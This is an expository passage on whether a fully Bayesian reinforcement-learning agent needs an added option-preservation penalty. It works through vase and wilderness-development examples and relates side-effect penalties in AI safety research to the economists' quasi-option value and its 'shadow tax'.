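# Whether a Fully Bayesian Reinforcement-Learning Agent Needs a Separate Option-Preservation Penalty

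## Background: Bayesian agents, irreversible actions and penalties

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents, usually programs, that choose actions one after another to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that scores what happens. Suppose an agent controls a household robot that has to carry one box across a room in the morning and six in the afternoon. A large vase stands in the direct path. Going straight through, rather than around the vase, saves a minute per box but smashes the vase on the first pass, leaving the path clear for good. The owners are clearing out the house and do not yet know whether they want to keep the vase, but they will decide at noon and tell the robot.

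Suppose each saved minute scores 1, and an unbroken vase at the end of the day scores 10 if the owners want it and 0 if they do not, with both cases equally likely. We can compare four plans.

| Plan | Owners want the vase | Owners do not want it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through from the morning on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Go around all day | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Go around in the morning, through in the afternoon | 6 | 6 | 6 |
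| Go around in the morning, then do what the owners' decision calls for | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The best plan depends on what the owners will say later, and the robot can follow it only if it spares the vase in the morning. Once the robot has gone around the vase, choosing after the owners speak instead of before raises the average from 6 to 8. That gain of 2 is the value of information, which economists call quasi-option value when, as here, it depends on postponing an irreversible action.

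### States, beliefs and the Bayes-adaptive problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$ (where the robot and the boxes are, whether the vase is whole), a set of actions $a$, a probability for each next state $s'$ given the present state and action, and a reward $R(s,a)$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The vase example covers a single day and omits discounting. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

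An agent that knows the whole MDP only has to plan, but if it doesn't, it can start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible MDPs, and update it to a posterior as evidence arrives. In the method described in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999), each experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. After each one, the agent multiplies the probability of every candidate MDP by the probability that MDP gave to the experience, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The agent's current distribution is its belief, $b$.

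The Bayes-adaptive MDP makes the belief part of the state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call the pair of physical state and belief a hyper-state. The agent does not know how the physical world moves, but it can work out how hyper-states move. Averaging over the candidate MDPs gives a probability for each next state, and once a next state has appeared, Bayes' rule fixes the next belief. An unknown MDP thereby becomes a larger known one, which ordinary planning methods could in principle solve. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the Bellman equation, the recursive formula for the value of acting optimally. With the average reward written in for cases where the reward is also uncertain, it reads:

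$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \bar R(s,b,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s', b') \Big], \qquad b' = \mathrm{BU}(s,b,a,s')$$

Here $\bar R$ is the expected reward under the belief $b$, $P$ is the averaged probability of the next state, and BU is the Bayesian update. Messages to the agent, such as the owners' decision, count as part of $s'$. A Bayes-adaptive agent is one that plans with this equation.

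We can find the value of each morning action by working backwards from noon. If the vase is whole and the owners want it, the afternoon is worth 10. If it is whole and they do not want it, the robot goes through and gets 6. If it is already broken, the afternoon is worth 6 whatever they say. In the morning, then, going around is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, and going through is worth 1 + 6 = 7. Future learning enters the equation only through $b'$. The equation takes the best afternoon action for each answer the owners might give, then averages over those answers. It gets this case right without a separate term for information or for open options.

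The owners speak at noon whichever way the robot went, so its morning choice affects only whether it can use what it hears. In other problems the agent has to give up reward to get information. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating brings a sure reward of 21. One time in ten a neighbouring bush has better food, and the trip there subtracts 5 from the caterpillar's reward. A sufficiently patient caterpillar goes to look, because it can stay if it finds better food and return for good if it does not. The same equation applies to both kinds of problem, and it assigns no value to knowledge that could not raise later reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point about optimal exploration in general.

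### The non-anticipating planner

Now change one symbol. On the right-hand side, put the present belief where the updated one stood:

$$W(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ \bar R(s,b,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, W(s', b) \Big]$$

An agent that plans with $W$ is a non-anticipating planner. It may update its belief correctly after every observation and then replan, but its plans never account for future updates. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses separate functions for how beliefs actually change during execution and how the planner predicts they will change. For a non-anticipating planner, the predicted change is always zero.

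In the vase problem, this planner calculates in the morning that if it keeps the vase whole, it can choose between two plans for the afternoon, one worth 5 on average and the other worth 6. Going through at once is worth 7, so it does that. At noon it receives the owners' decision and updates its belief, but by then the update can't affect the outcome. It has the same prior and reward function as the Bayes-adaptive robot, so it gets 7 instead of 8 entirely because of how it plans.

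This way of planning is common and has several names. Dearden and colleagues describe the standard approach in model-based reinforcement learning as estimating a model and then acting as though the estimate were correct. Control theorists call it certainty equivalence, which *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes as replacing the unknown parameter with its current mean estimate. In economics, *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making* (Cogley and Sargent, 2008) studies a version of David Kreps's "anticipated utility" model, in which decision makers update by Bayes' law but ignore future updating when they optimise. It compares the model with the exact Bayesian rule in several consumption-smoothing problems, where the model did better than an approximation that assumed the probabilities were already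 known.

So ignoring one's own future learning is not always a bad approximation. In some problems it may not worsen the agent's decisions at all. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) examines when certainty equivalence is optimal even though each action also determines how informative the next measurement will be. The approximation works poorly in the vase problem because the mistake cannot be undone.

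The main reason to accept the approximation is that exact planning takes too much computation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that if every state can follow every other, the number of reachable hyper-states grows as the number of states raised to the power of the planning horizon. With ten states and a horizon of ten steps, that gives ten billion. Practical planning algorithms therefore approximate, and many take little or no account of what the agent will learn later.

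### Uncertainty about the world and about what is wanted

The robot might be uncertain about how the world works, such as whether the vase would survive a knock. It might also be uncertain about the goal, as in the example, where it doesn't know whether anyone wants the vase. Both kinds of uncertainty can be modelled in similar ways. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the Bayes-adaptive MDP extends readily to unknown rewards by adding beliefs about the reward to the hyper-state, although most research assumes the reward is known.

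The robot gets evidence about the effects of its actions and about its owners' wishes from different sources. If it knocks the vase, it sees whether the vase breaks. In the textbook problem with unknown rewards, the agent also sees each reward as it collects it, as a gambler learns what a slot machine pays by playing. But the robot learns nothing about what its owners want by carrying boxes. Somebody has to tell it, or it has to infer their wishes from what they do.

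Without the noon announcement, the belief about the vase never changes. Then $b'$ equals $b$ all day, the two equations above give the same answer, and the Bayes-adaptive robot also goes through the vase, 7 against 6. It is still uncertain, but its uncertainty affects its actions only through the average. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered this in *Inverse Reward Design*, where they built agents that treat the reward function they receive as evidence about the intended one. They observe that maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is equivalent to planning with the mean of that distribution. To make uncertainty affect the plan beyond the mean, they had their agents plan for the worst case among sampled reward functions instead.

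Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, show how much a later signal changes. In one version of their model, a human reveals the true reward function with a fixed probability $p$ at each step, and the agent has no other way to learn it. Until that happens, the agent does best by maximising

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

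with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The expectation runs over the reward functions the human might have in mind, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve from state $s$ if $R$ turned out to be the right one. The term multiplied by $p$ is the value of standing somewhere from which many goals are still within reach. As $p$ falls towards zero that term vanishes, and only the average reward is left.

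An agent can account for future information about its reward only if its own model represents that information. If the designers intend to correct the robot next week but its model doesn't represent that correction, its calculation gives no weight to being correctable. If its model does represent further information about the reward, the agent has to balance collecting reward now, learning about the true reward, and preserving the ability to pursue that reward later, as Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) describe in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. It cannot settle every question before acting. They remark that nobody wants a household robot that must find out how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake.

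### What a correct prior guarantees

A correct prior matches the actual frequencies of the environments and goals the agent may face. If half of the households the robot may serve want their vase, a prior of one half is correct. Lidayan and colleagues define a Bayes-optimal algorithm as one that maximises expected performance, while learning, over MDPs drawn from the prior. When the prior is also correct, this expected performance equals the actual average across households. The robot then earns an average of 8 per household, and no other policy with the same information earns more.

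The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose one household in five wants the vase, and the robot's prior reflects that. Waiting is now worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, and going through is still worth 7. The robot therefore goes through, and in one household out of five it destroys something the owners would have asked for an hour or two later. The robot is working correctly, since going through gains 1 over waiting in each of four households and loses 3 in the fifth. Someone who finds this unacceptable may think the figure of 10 is too low. If it were 12, waiting would be worth 7.2 and the robot would spare the vase.

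The same limit applies to learning. Lidayan and colleagues note that Bayes-optimal agents explore only when they expect it to increase their return, so they may never discover the best policy for the world they are in. For example, an impatient caterpillar stays on its weed even when the bush is better.

An agent with an incorrect prior is not guaranteed even the best average result. A robot that assumes one household in five when the truth is one in two will go through every time and average 7, when it could have averaged 8. This is one form of misspecification, which covers errors in the reward function, the world-model or the prior, including a prior that gives the truth zero probability. Extra doubt can make an overconfident robot easier to correct, but a robot with too much doubt gets little done. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a robot deciding whether to leave a human able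 to switch it off, finds that the robot is most valuable when the variance of its beliefs matches that of the true Bayesian posterior.

### Adding a penalty

Safety researchers have proposed a different protection for things like vases, which leaves the agent's beliefs alone and changes its objective:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)$$

An option-preservation penalty penalizes an agent for reducing or changing what it could reach or achieve later, and proposals differ in how they measure this. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the penalty as a deviation from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. They prefer a weighted penalty to a flat ban because some tasks require irreversible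 steps. An agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable could not break eggs for an omelette, even if its owners wanted one.

The case for such penalties rests on what people may want in the future. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because the agent may later get another task in the same environment. If it has broken a vase, for example, it can't later put flowers in it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagine a factory robot that wrecks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function. The designers can correct the function at once, but the equipment stays broken. They loosely interpret $\lambda$ as expressing how strongly the designer suspects that the reward function is wrong.

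A Bayes-adaptive agent already allows for future wants, provided that its prior includes them and its model includes the information that will reveal them. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 3 for smashing the vase. For the non-anticipating planner, the value of going through in the morning falls from 7 to 4, while sparing the vase is worth 5, so it now goes around. At noon it still takes the shortcut if the owners do not want the vase, so it achieves the full average of 8, not counting the penalty. The penalty has made up for a defect in its planning. The Bayes-adaptive robot had already compared 8 with 7 and gone around without a penalty, so adding one would count the same loss twice. A penalty of 3 happens not to change its behaviour, but a larger one could.

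Whether an option-preservation penalty is redundant therefore depends on the agent. The question is when the penalty counts the same value twice, and when it compensates for a wrong reward function, a wrong model or prior, or planning that does not look far enough ahead.

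## Why economists treat quasi-option value as a correction

Economists studied the robot's problem in the 1970s, with wilderness in place of the vase. Analysts usually evaluated a dam or a mine by cost-benefit analysis. They estimated each year's benefits and costs, discounted them, and recommended building if the total (the net present value) was positive. If a benefit was uncertain, they used its average. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry that year showed that this test favours building too much when the project permanently destroys something whose value the planner will later learn. Arrow and Fisher called the amount the test leaves out quasi-option value (QOV). *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi 1993) explains that "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value, which comes from people's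 aversion to risk. QOV arises even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome.

### The two-period problem

A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development can't be undone, so a planner who develops in the first period has no decision left in the second. The planner knows at the start what development is worth in the first period, but learns what it is worth in the second only between the two periods, whether or not the land has been developed.

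Suppose developing a valley pays 2 in the first period. In the second, it pays either +6 or −6 with equal chance, net of what the wild valley would have been worth. The −6 might occur because a plant that grows only there turns out to have a medical use. An undeveloped valley scores 0. A planner who waits learns which case holds and can then develop, collecting the second-period payoff but not the 2. There is no discounting.

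### Three values of waiting

How much waiting is worth depends on what the planner takes into account. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes three answers. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the decisions in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land, $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the payoffs, and $\theta$ for the unknown fact. The value of leaving the land alone in the first period is then one of these:

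$$V^l(0) = u_1(0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_2} u_2(0,x_2,\theta)\Big]$$

$$V^p(0) = u_1(0) + \max_{x_2} \mathbb{E}\big[u_2(0,x_2,\theta)\big]$$

$$V^n(0) = u_1(0) + \mathbb{E}\big[u_2(0,0,\theta)\big]$$

The letter $l$ stands for learning. The planner learns $\theta$ before making the second decision, so in the valley it develops in the good case and leaves the land alone in the bad one, for an average of ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. The letter $p$ stands for postponement. The planner knows it can still develop later but expects to learn nothing in the meantime, so it sees two plans that both average 0. The letter $n$ stands for now or never. Land left wild in the first period stays wild, which is also worth 0. Developing at once is worth 2 under all three, because it leaves no second decision to make.

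QOV is the difference that learning makes to a planner who has waited. Traeger adds a simple option value (SOV), the worth of being able to act later even if nothing new comes to light:

$$\mathrm{QOV} = V^l(0) - V^p(0), \qquad \mathrm{SOV} = V^p(0) - V^n(0)$$

Neither value can be negative, because a planner with a second chance doesn't have to use it, and picking the best action in each case does at least as well on average as picking one action for all cases. The net present value (NPV) is the value of developing now, $V(1)$, minus the now-or-never value $V^n(0)$.

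The correct rule is to act now only if $V(1)$ exceeds $V^l(0)$. Subtract $V^n(0)$ from both sides and the rule becomes

$$\mathrm{NPV} > \mathrm{QOV} + \mathrm{SOV}$$

The vase from the earlier example fits the same scheme, with smashing it in the morning as the irreversible act.

| | Valley | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 2 | 7 |
| Wait, with learning | 3 | 8 |
| Postpone, without learning | 0 | 6 |
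| Never act | 0 | 5 |
| NPV | 2 | 2 |
| QOV | 3 | 2 |
| SOV | 0 | 1 |

In the valley, QOV alone exceeds the NPV, so the planner should wait. With the vase, QOV only equals the NPV, and adding the SOV of 1 makes waiting the better choice. The robot that spares the vase in the morning can still use the shortcut in the afternoon, so it loses less by waiting than by giving up the shortcut altogether.

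Traeger gives an example in which neither the SOV nor the QOV is enough alone to justify waiting. A project costs 1 and then returns 4 or 0 with equal probability, so the NPV of investing now is 1. If the discount factor between periods is β, the SOV is β and the QOV is half of β. At β = 0.9, these are 0.9 and 0.45. Each is less than the NPV, but their sum is 1.35, so the investor should wait. Waiting and investing now are equally good at β = ⅔.

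QOV is positive only if the news could change the decision. Suppose the bad case in the valley paid +1 instead of −6. The payoff would still be uncertain and development still irreversible, but a planner who waited would develop regardless of the news, so QOV would be zero. Graham-Tomasi likewise proves that, in problems with many periods, better information gives a reason to hold back only if some messages would make the planner regret earlier development and others would not.

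A survey of the valley must also be right more than five times in six for waiting to be the better choice. If it is right only three times in four, a favourable report raises the average payoff of developing to ¾ × 6 − ¼ × 6 = 3. Such a report comes half the time, so waiting for it is worth 1.5. The planner should instead develop at once, which is worth 2.

### The charge that corrects the decision

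A non-anticipating planner compares 2 with 0 and develops the valley, averaging 2 when it could have averaged 3. Resource economists call this way of planning "passive adaptive management". *The Treatment of Uncertainty and Learning in the Economics of Natural Resource* (LaRiviere, Kling and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with an active kind that plans for learning. Cost-benefit analysts make a similar mistake when they replace uncertain future benefits with their averages. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) concedes that this may look irrational and says he is one of the generations of analysts who have done it.

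One remedy is to leave the planner's reasoning alone and put a charge on development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the size of this "shadow tax". The non-anticipating planner compares $V^p(0)$ with $V(1)$ when it should compare $V^l(0)$ with $V(1)$. A charge $T$ on developing closes the gap if

$$V^p(0) - \big[V(1) - T\big] = V^l(0) - V(1)$$

The $V(1)$ terms cancel, leaving $T = V^l(0) - V^p(0)$, which is the QOV. In the valley the charge is 3. Developing now scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the planner waits, learns which case holds, and develops only in the good one, scoring 3 on average. An equal subsidy for preservation would have the same effect, and *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) presents it that way.

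Any charge above 2 would have made this planner wait, but only a charge of 3 leads to the right decision whatever development pays in the first period. If development paid 4, developing at once would be better. A planner charged 3 would still gain 1 and go ahead, while a charge of 5 would wrongly stop it. If development paid 2.7, waiting would be better, but a planner charged only 2.5 would develop.

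*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes the tax as the expected loss in the cases where the planner would want to reverse its decision and cannot. In the valley, that is a one-in-two chance of losing 6, or 3. The tax should apply only in the first period. By the second period the planner has its answer, and a large enough tax would stop it from collecting the +6.

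The charge covers QOV but not SOV because a non-anticipating planner already knows that it can act later and ignores only what it will have learned by then. An analyst who treats the project as now or never ignores both the option to act later and the learning, and so needs a charge of QOV plus SOV.

To show how large QOV might be in practice, Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, work through a partly hypothetical case. In the 1970s, a search in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco found a perennial wild relative of corn. Clearing the land for a modern hybrid crop would have wiped it out. They assume a one-in-four chance that preserving the land brings any benefit, and put the average future benefit at $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. QOV still comes to $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead in the first period only if its benefits in that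 period exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop for any surplus.

### Quasi-option value and the value of information

QOV resembles the expected value of information in decision theory, which is the average result of the best plan with the information minus the average result of the best plan without it. *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (Conrad, 1980) equated the two. Michael Hanemann then showed, in a working paper and later in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), that QOV is the value of information conditional on the planner not developing in the first period.

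The condition matters because a planner without news might not have waited. In the valley, the best plan without news is to develop, for 2, and the best plan with news is to wait, for 3. News is therefore worth 1, and a planner should pay no more than that to have it arrive. QOV is 3 because it compares waiting with news to waiting without, and waiting without news is a plan that nobody in this position would choose. Changing the payoff of developing now produces each possible case:

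| Developing now pays | Best plan without news | Best plan with news | Value of information | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Wait, 0 | Wait, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Develop, 2 | Wait, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Develop, 4 | Develop, 4 | 0 | 3 |

No other combination is possible, because news raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of developing unchanged, so it can never switch a planner from waiting to developing in the first period. In symbols, if the planner waits with or without news, the value of information is $V^l(0) - V^p(0)$, which is QOV. If news switches the planner from developing to waiting, the value of information is $V^l(0) - V(1)$, which is smaller than QOV because $V(1)$ exceeds $V^p(0)$. If the planner develops either way, the value of information is zero. So when the choice is all or nothing, QOV is at least as large as the value of information, and Fisher and Krutilla reach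 the same result. Conrad's numerical example made the two equal because, as Graham-Tomasi points out, it implicitly assumed a planner who preserves the land with or without news.

Investment theory has a different option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined in a 1994 book. It is the value of the best plan when the investor can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. In the valley that is 3 − 2 = 1. Fisher argued that this is the same quantity as QOV, but his subtraction is valid only if waiting is the better choice both with and without news. Traeger, extending a result by Mensink and Requate, shows that the two generally differ, because QOV is the value of learning for someone who postpones, whereas the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from postponing for someone who will learn. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit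 analysis, adds to the confusion by defining QOV as the value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving for ever, which also gives 1. A charge of 1 would be too small to protect the valley. Development would still score 1, above the 0 that a non-anticipating planner assigns to waiting, so the planner would develop.

### Fisher and Hanemann's answer to Freeman

The clearest statement of what QOV is for is in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 reply to Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984). They read Freeman as denying both that QOV is always positive and that the prospect of information strengthens the case for waiting. They replied that he had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation, $V^l(0) - V(1)$. In the valley example, the net benefit of preservation is 3 − 2 = 1. If developing now paid 4, the net benefit would be −1 and immediate development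 would be right, but QOV would still be 3. A positive QOV means that a planner who ignores learning undervalues waiting, but waiting may still not be the best choice.

Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that QOV cannot be estimated separately and that it is a result of a well-structured decision analysis, not an input to one. They add that QOV is "not a separate component of benefit" if the analyst takes proper account of the prospect of learning. They contrast it with existence value, which is what people would pay for a place to survive even if they never went there. Existence value is a benefit in its own right, so an analysis that omits it is incomplete however well the analyst plans. Analysts miss QOV only when they replace uncertain quantities with their averages even though the decision could wait for the facts. Fisher and Hanemann write that "the needed correction is quasi-option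 value" for that error.

Freeman and colleagues later took the point further in a textbook that the OECD chapter quotes. They write that a decision-maker who knows how to plan in sequence has no reason to calculate QOV, because "the best decision is already known". In the valley example, a planner who wants to set the charge at exactly 3 must first work out what waiting is worth with learning, and can then simply compare 3 with 2. The charge is therefore useful only to a planner who has not done that calculation. Adding it afterwards would count the same value twice.

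The argument also holds for more than two periods. Graham-Tomasi writes the many-period problem in the same form as the Bayes-adaptive equation, with the stock of the resource as the physical state. QOV is not a term in that equation. It appears only when he compares the planner who solves this problem with one who ignores some of the future information, and asks what tax would make the second planner behave like the first.

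### When the planner can develop part of the land

Arrow and Fisher's planner could develop any fraction of the land, but the benefits were proportional to the area developed, so the best choice was always all or nothing. When benefits are not proportional to area, the tax and the value of information are no longer two forms of the same quantity. Suppose that developing a fraction $f$ of the valley in the first period pays $4f - 2f^2$. The best sites are developed first, and developing the whole valley still pays 2. The second-period payoff is still +6 or −6 for the whole valley, and a proportional share of that for any part.

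A non-anticipating planner sees an average second-period payoff of 0 and develops everything. A planner who expects to learn will develop the rest of the valley in the good case and be stuck with a loss of $6f$ in the bad one. Its total is

$$4f - 2f^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) - \tfrac{1}{2}(6f) = 3 + f - 2f^2$$

which is highest at $f = ¼$, where it equals 3.125. A tax of 3 per whole valley, charged in proportion to the area, leads the non-anticipating planner to the same quarter. A flat fee of 3 for touching the valley at all leads it to develop nothing, and it averages 3. The value of information is 3.125 − 2 = 1.125, a different quantity from either charge. Graham-Tomasi therefore proposed separate names: "quasi-option tax" for the charge per unit, and QOV for the change in total net benefits.

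In this example, the prospect of learning still reduces early development, from the whole valley to a quarter. Hanemann showed that it need not do so when the planner can choose any level of development, and later work looked for the conditions under which it does. Epstein considered a firm that must buy its machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price may instead lead this firm to buy more machinery at the start, depending on returns to scale and how easily labour can replace machinery.

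Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think such exceptions matter less than earlier authors supposed. They define the effect as a move towards the first choice that leaves the most freedom later, which is not always the smallest investment, and argue that the firm is no exception under this definition. They also argue that conditions others had called necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They accept two real violations but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. So for a planner with intermediate choices, learning usually favours caution, but the sign and size of the charge depend on the payoffs.

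### When only development brings the news

A more serious limit is that the information may depend on what the planner does. So far the answer about the valley has arrived whatever the planner did, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Under dependent learning, development itself produces the information. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where planners have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities. Freeman had already raised dependent learning, as had Miller and Lad (1984) in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Fisher and Hanemann agree that it strengthens the case for some development.

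In the earlier valley example with payoffs proportional to area, if nobody learns anything unless someone develops, a planner who leaves the valley alone in the first period knows no more in the second. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and QOV is zero. Developing everything is worth 2. A charge of 3 would make the planner wait even though waiting brings no information, and the planner would lose 2 on average.

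If any amount of development reveals the answer, as Freeman assumed, the planner can do better than either option by first developing a tenth of the valley as a pilot, which pays 0.2 at once. In the good case, the planner then develops the rest and collects 6. In the bad case, the planner loses 0.6. The average is 0.2 + 3 − 0.3 = 2.9. A proportional tax of 3 would rule out this pilot too, because a non-anticipating planner sees only 0.2 in gains against 0.3 in tax. If developing a tenth of the valley revealed little, a larger pilot might be best. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how quickly the information gained from further development diminishes.

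They also think that independent learning is often the better description of conservation problems. The main uncertainty is usually what the wild land is worth, and biologists can resolve that by studying the medicinal properties of its plants, without developing the land. Research may even need the land intact, which would strengthen the argument for waiting. But they regard which description fits as an empirical question, to be answered case by case.

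Learning by trial also requires the results to arrive in time. Fisher and Krutilla discuss the ozone-damaging gases once common in refrigerators. Much of the gas escapes only after the owner scraps the refrigerator, and the resulting skin cancers appear later still. A planner who kept producing refrigerators to learn about the harm would have committed to years of further damage before the first clear results came in.

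## The view that a correct Bayesian agent needs no penalty

Economists charge a planner for quasi-option value because the planner has left it out. A Bayes-adaptive agent has not left it out, as we can check term by term. Write $Q^*(s,b,a)$ for the quantity in square brackets in the Bellman equation, which is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. In the valley, the state records whether the land is wild or developed, and the news about $\theta$ arrives as part of the next state. After waiting, the agent's updated belief $b'$ puts all its probability on the true $\theta$, so $V^*(s',b')$ is the best second-period payoff for that $\theta$. Averaging over the possible news gives

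$$Q^*(\text{wild},b,\text{wait}) = u_1(0) + \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\max_{x_2} u_2(0,x_2,\theta) = V^l(0) = V^n(0) + \mathrm{SOV} + \mathrm{QOV}$$

The expression with the sum is the economists' value of waiting with learning. The last step follows from the definitions of SOV and QOV, and Traeger calls their total the full value of sophistication. The three terms sum to 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 for the valley and 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 for the vase. QOV is how much the value of waiting would fall if the agent planned with $b$ when it should have used $b'$.

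Lidayan and colleagues split the Bayes-adaptive value in a similar way. Their value of opportunity is what the agent's physical state would be worth if it had learned nothing, and their value of information is what its accumulated knowledge adds. At noon, a robot that has an unbroken vase but no answer from the owners would take the shortcut and collect 6. If it hears that they want the vase, its position is worth 10, so the information is worth 4. If it hears that they don't, the information is worth 0. The average, 2, is the QOV of sparing the vase.

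Ignoring future learning can also make a plan look better than it is. Suppose a door either opens at the first push or is jammed for good, with equal probability. A non-anticipating planner gives each push a one-in-two chance, so it puts the chance that two pushes will open the door at three in four. A Bayes-adaptive agent foresees that a failed first push would show the door to be jammed, so it puts the chance at one in two. A penalty on lost options would not correct the planner's overestimate.

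### Why a penalty cannot raise the average

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ without any penalty, and $C(\pi)$ the expected total penalty it incurs. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J$. The agent with the penalty follows a policy $\pi_\lambda$ that maximises $J - \lambda C$. Then

$$J(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \max_\pi J(\pi) \;=\; J(\pi^*)$$

That is the whole proof. It holds for any penalty, however well designed, so long as the penalty changes only what the agent maximises and not what it can do or observe. Since $\pi_\lambda$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective, we can also bound the damage:

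$$0 \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big[C(\pi^*) - C(\pi_\lambda)\big]$$

A penalty is harmless if it does not change the agent's choices. Otherwise, it reduces the agent's expected reward by at most the weighted penalty that the agent avoids by choosing differently.

The benchmark here is the best policy for an agent that still has to learn. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal policy generally gets less reward than the best policy for a known MDP, because it may have to use actions to gather information. In the original valley, where developing now yields 2, a planner who knew $\theta$ from the start would develop at once in the good case for 8 and never in the bad case, averaging 4, while the Bayes-adaptive agent averages 3. No penalty can close that gap, because a penalty gives the agent no information about $\theta$.

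Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward leaves a Bayes-optimal agent's behaviour optimal in every problem if it has the form $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$, where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $\phi$ is a function that scores histories. Over the agent's lifetime, these terms cancel in pairs and leave a constant that no action can change. A charge of 3 for developing the valley fits this form only if the agent gets the 3 back by the end, and then the charge doesn't affect its decision. They also prove that any other added reward leads the agent to a worse policy in some problem.

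The researchers tested this on agents that had ten pulls to divide between two slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.9. An outer training process adjusted the agents' learning strategy, and the researchers added a reward to speed up training. When that reward was the number of pulls of whichever machine had paid first, training settled on agents that stuck with the bad machine if it happened to pay first. When they used the same count as $\phi$, training was faster and still reached the optimal strategy.

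### The double-counting case

If developing the valley yields 4 in the first period instead of 2, the planner should develop, because waiting is still worth 3. If the designers of a Bayes-adaptive agent still impose the economists' charge of 3 on first-period development, the agent compares 4 − 3 = 1 with 3 and waits. It collects 3 on average instead of 4, so the charge lowers its return by 1.

The same penalty leads a non-anticipating planner to the right decision, because that planner omits the 3 from its value for waiting. The Bayes-adaptive agent already includes the 3 there, so subtracting it from the value of development as well undervalues development relative to waiting by 3.

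| Developing now pays | Right choice | Non-anticipating planner with the charge | Bayes-adaptive agent with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wait | Waits (−1 against 0) | Waits (−1 against 3) |
| 4 | Develop | Develops (1 against 0) | Waits (1 against 3) and loses 1 |
| 7 | Develop | Develops (4 against 0) | Develops (4 against 3) |

We can work out in general when the mistake occurs. Suppose the charge is $\lambda$ times QOV. The agent then develops only if $V(1) - \lambda\,\mathrm{QOV}$ exceeds $V^l(0)$. Subtracting $V^n(0)$ from both sides, as in the derivation of the economists' rule, turns this into

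$$\mathrm{NPV} > (1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{QOV} + \mathrm{SOV}$$

The correct rule is $\mathrm{NPV} > \mathrm{QOV} + \mathrm{SOV}$. The agent therefore makes a mistake whenever

$$\mathrm{QOV} + \mathrm{SOV} \;<\; \mathrm{NPV} \;<\; (1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{QOV} + \mathrm{SOV}$$

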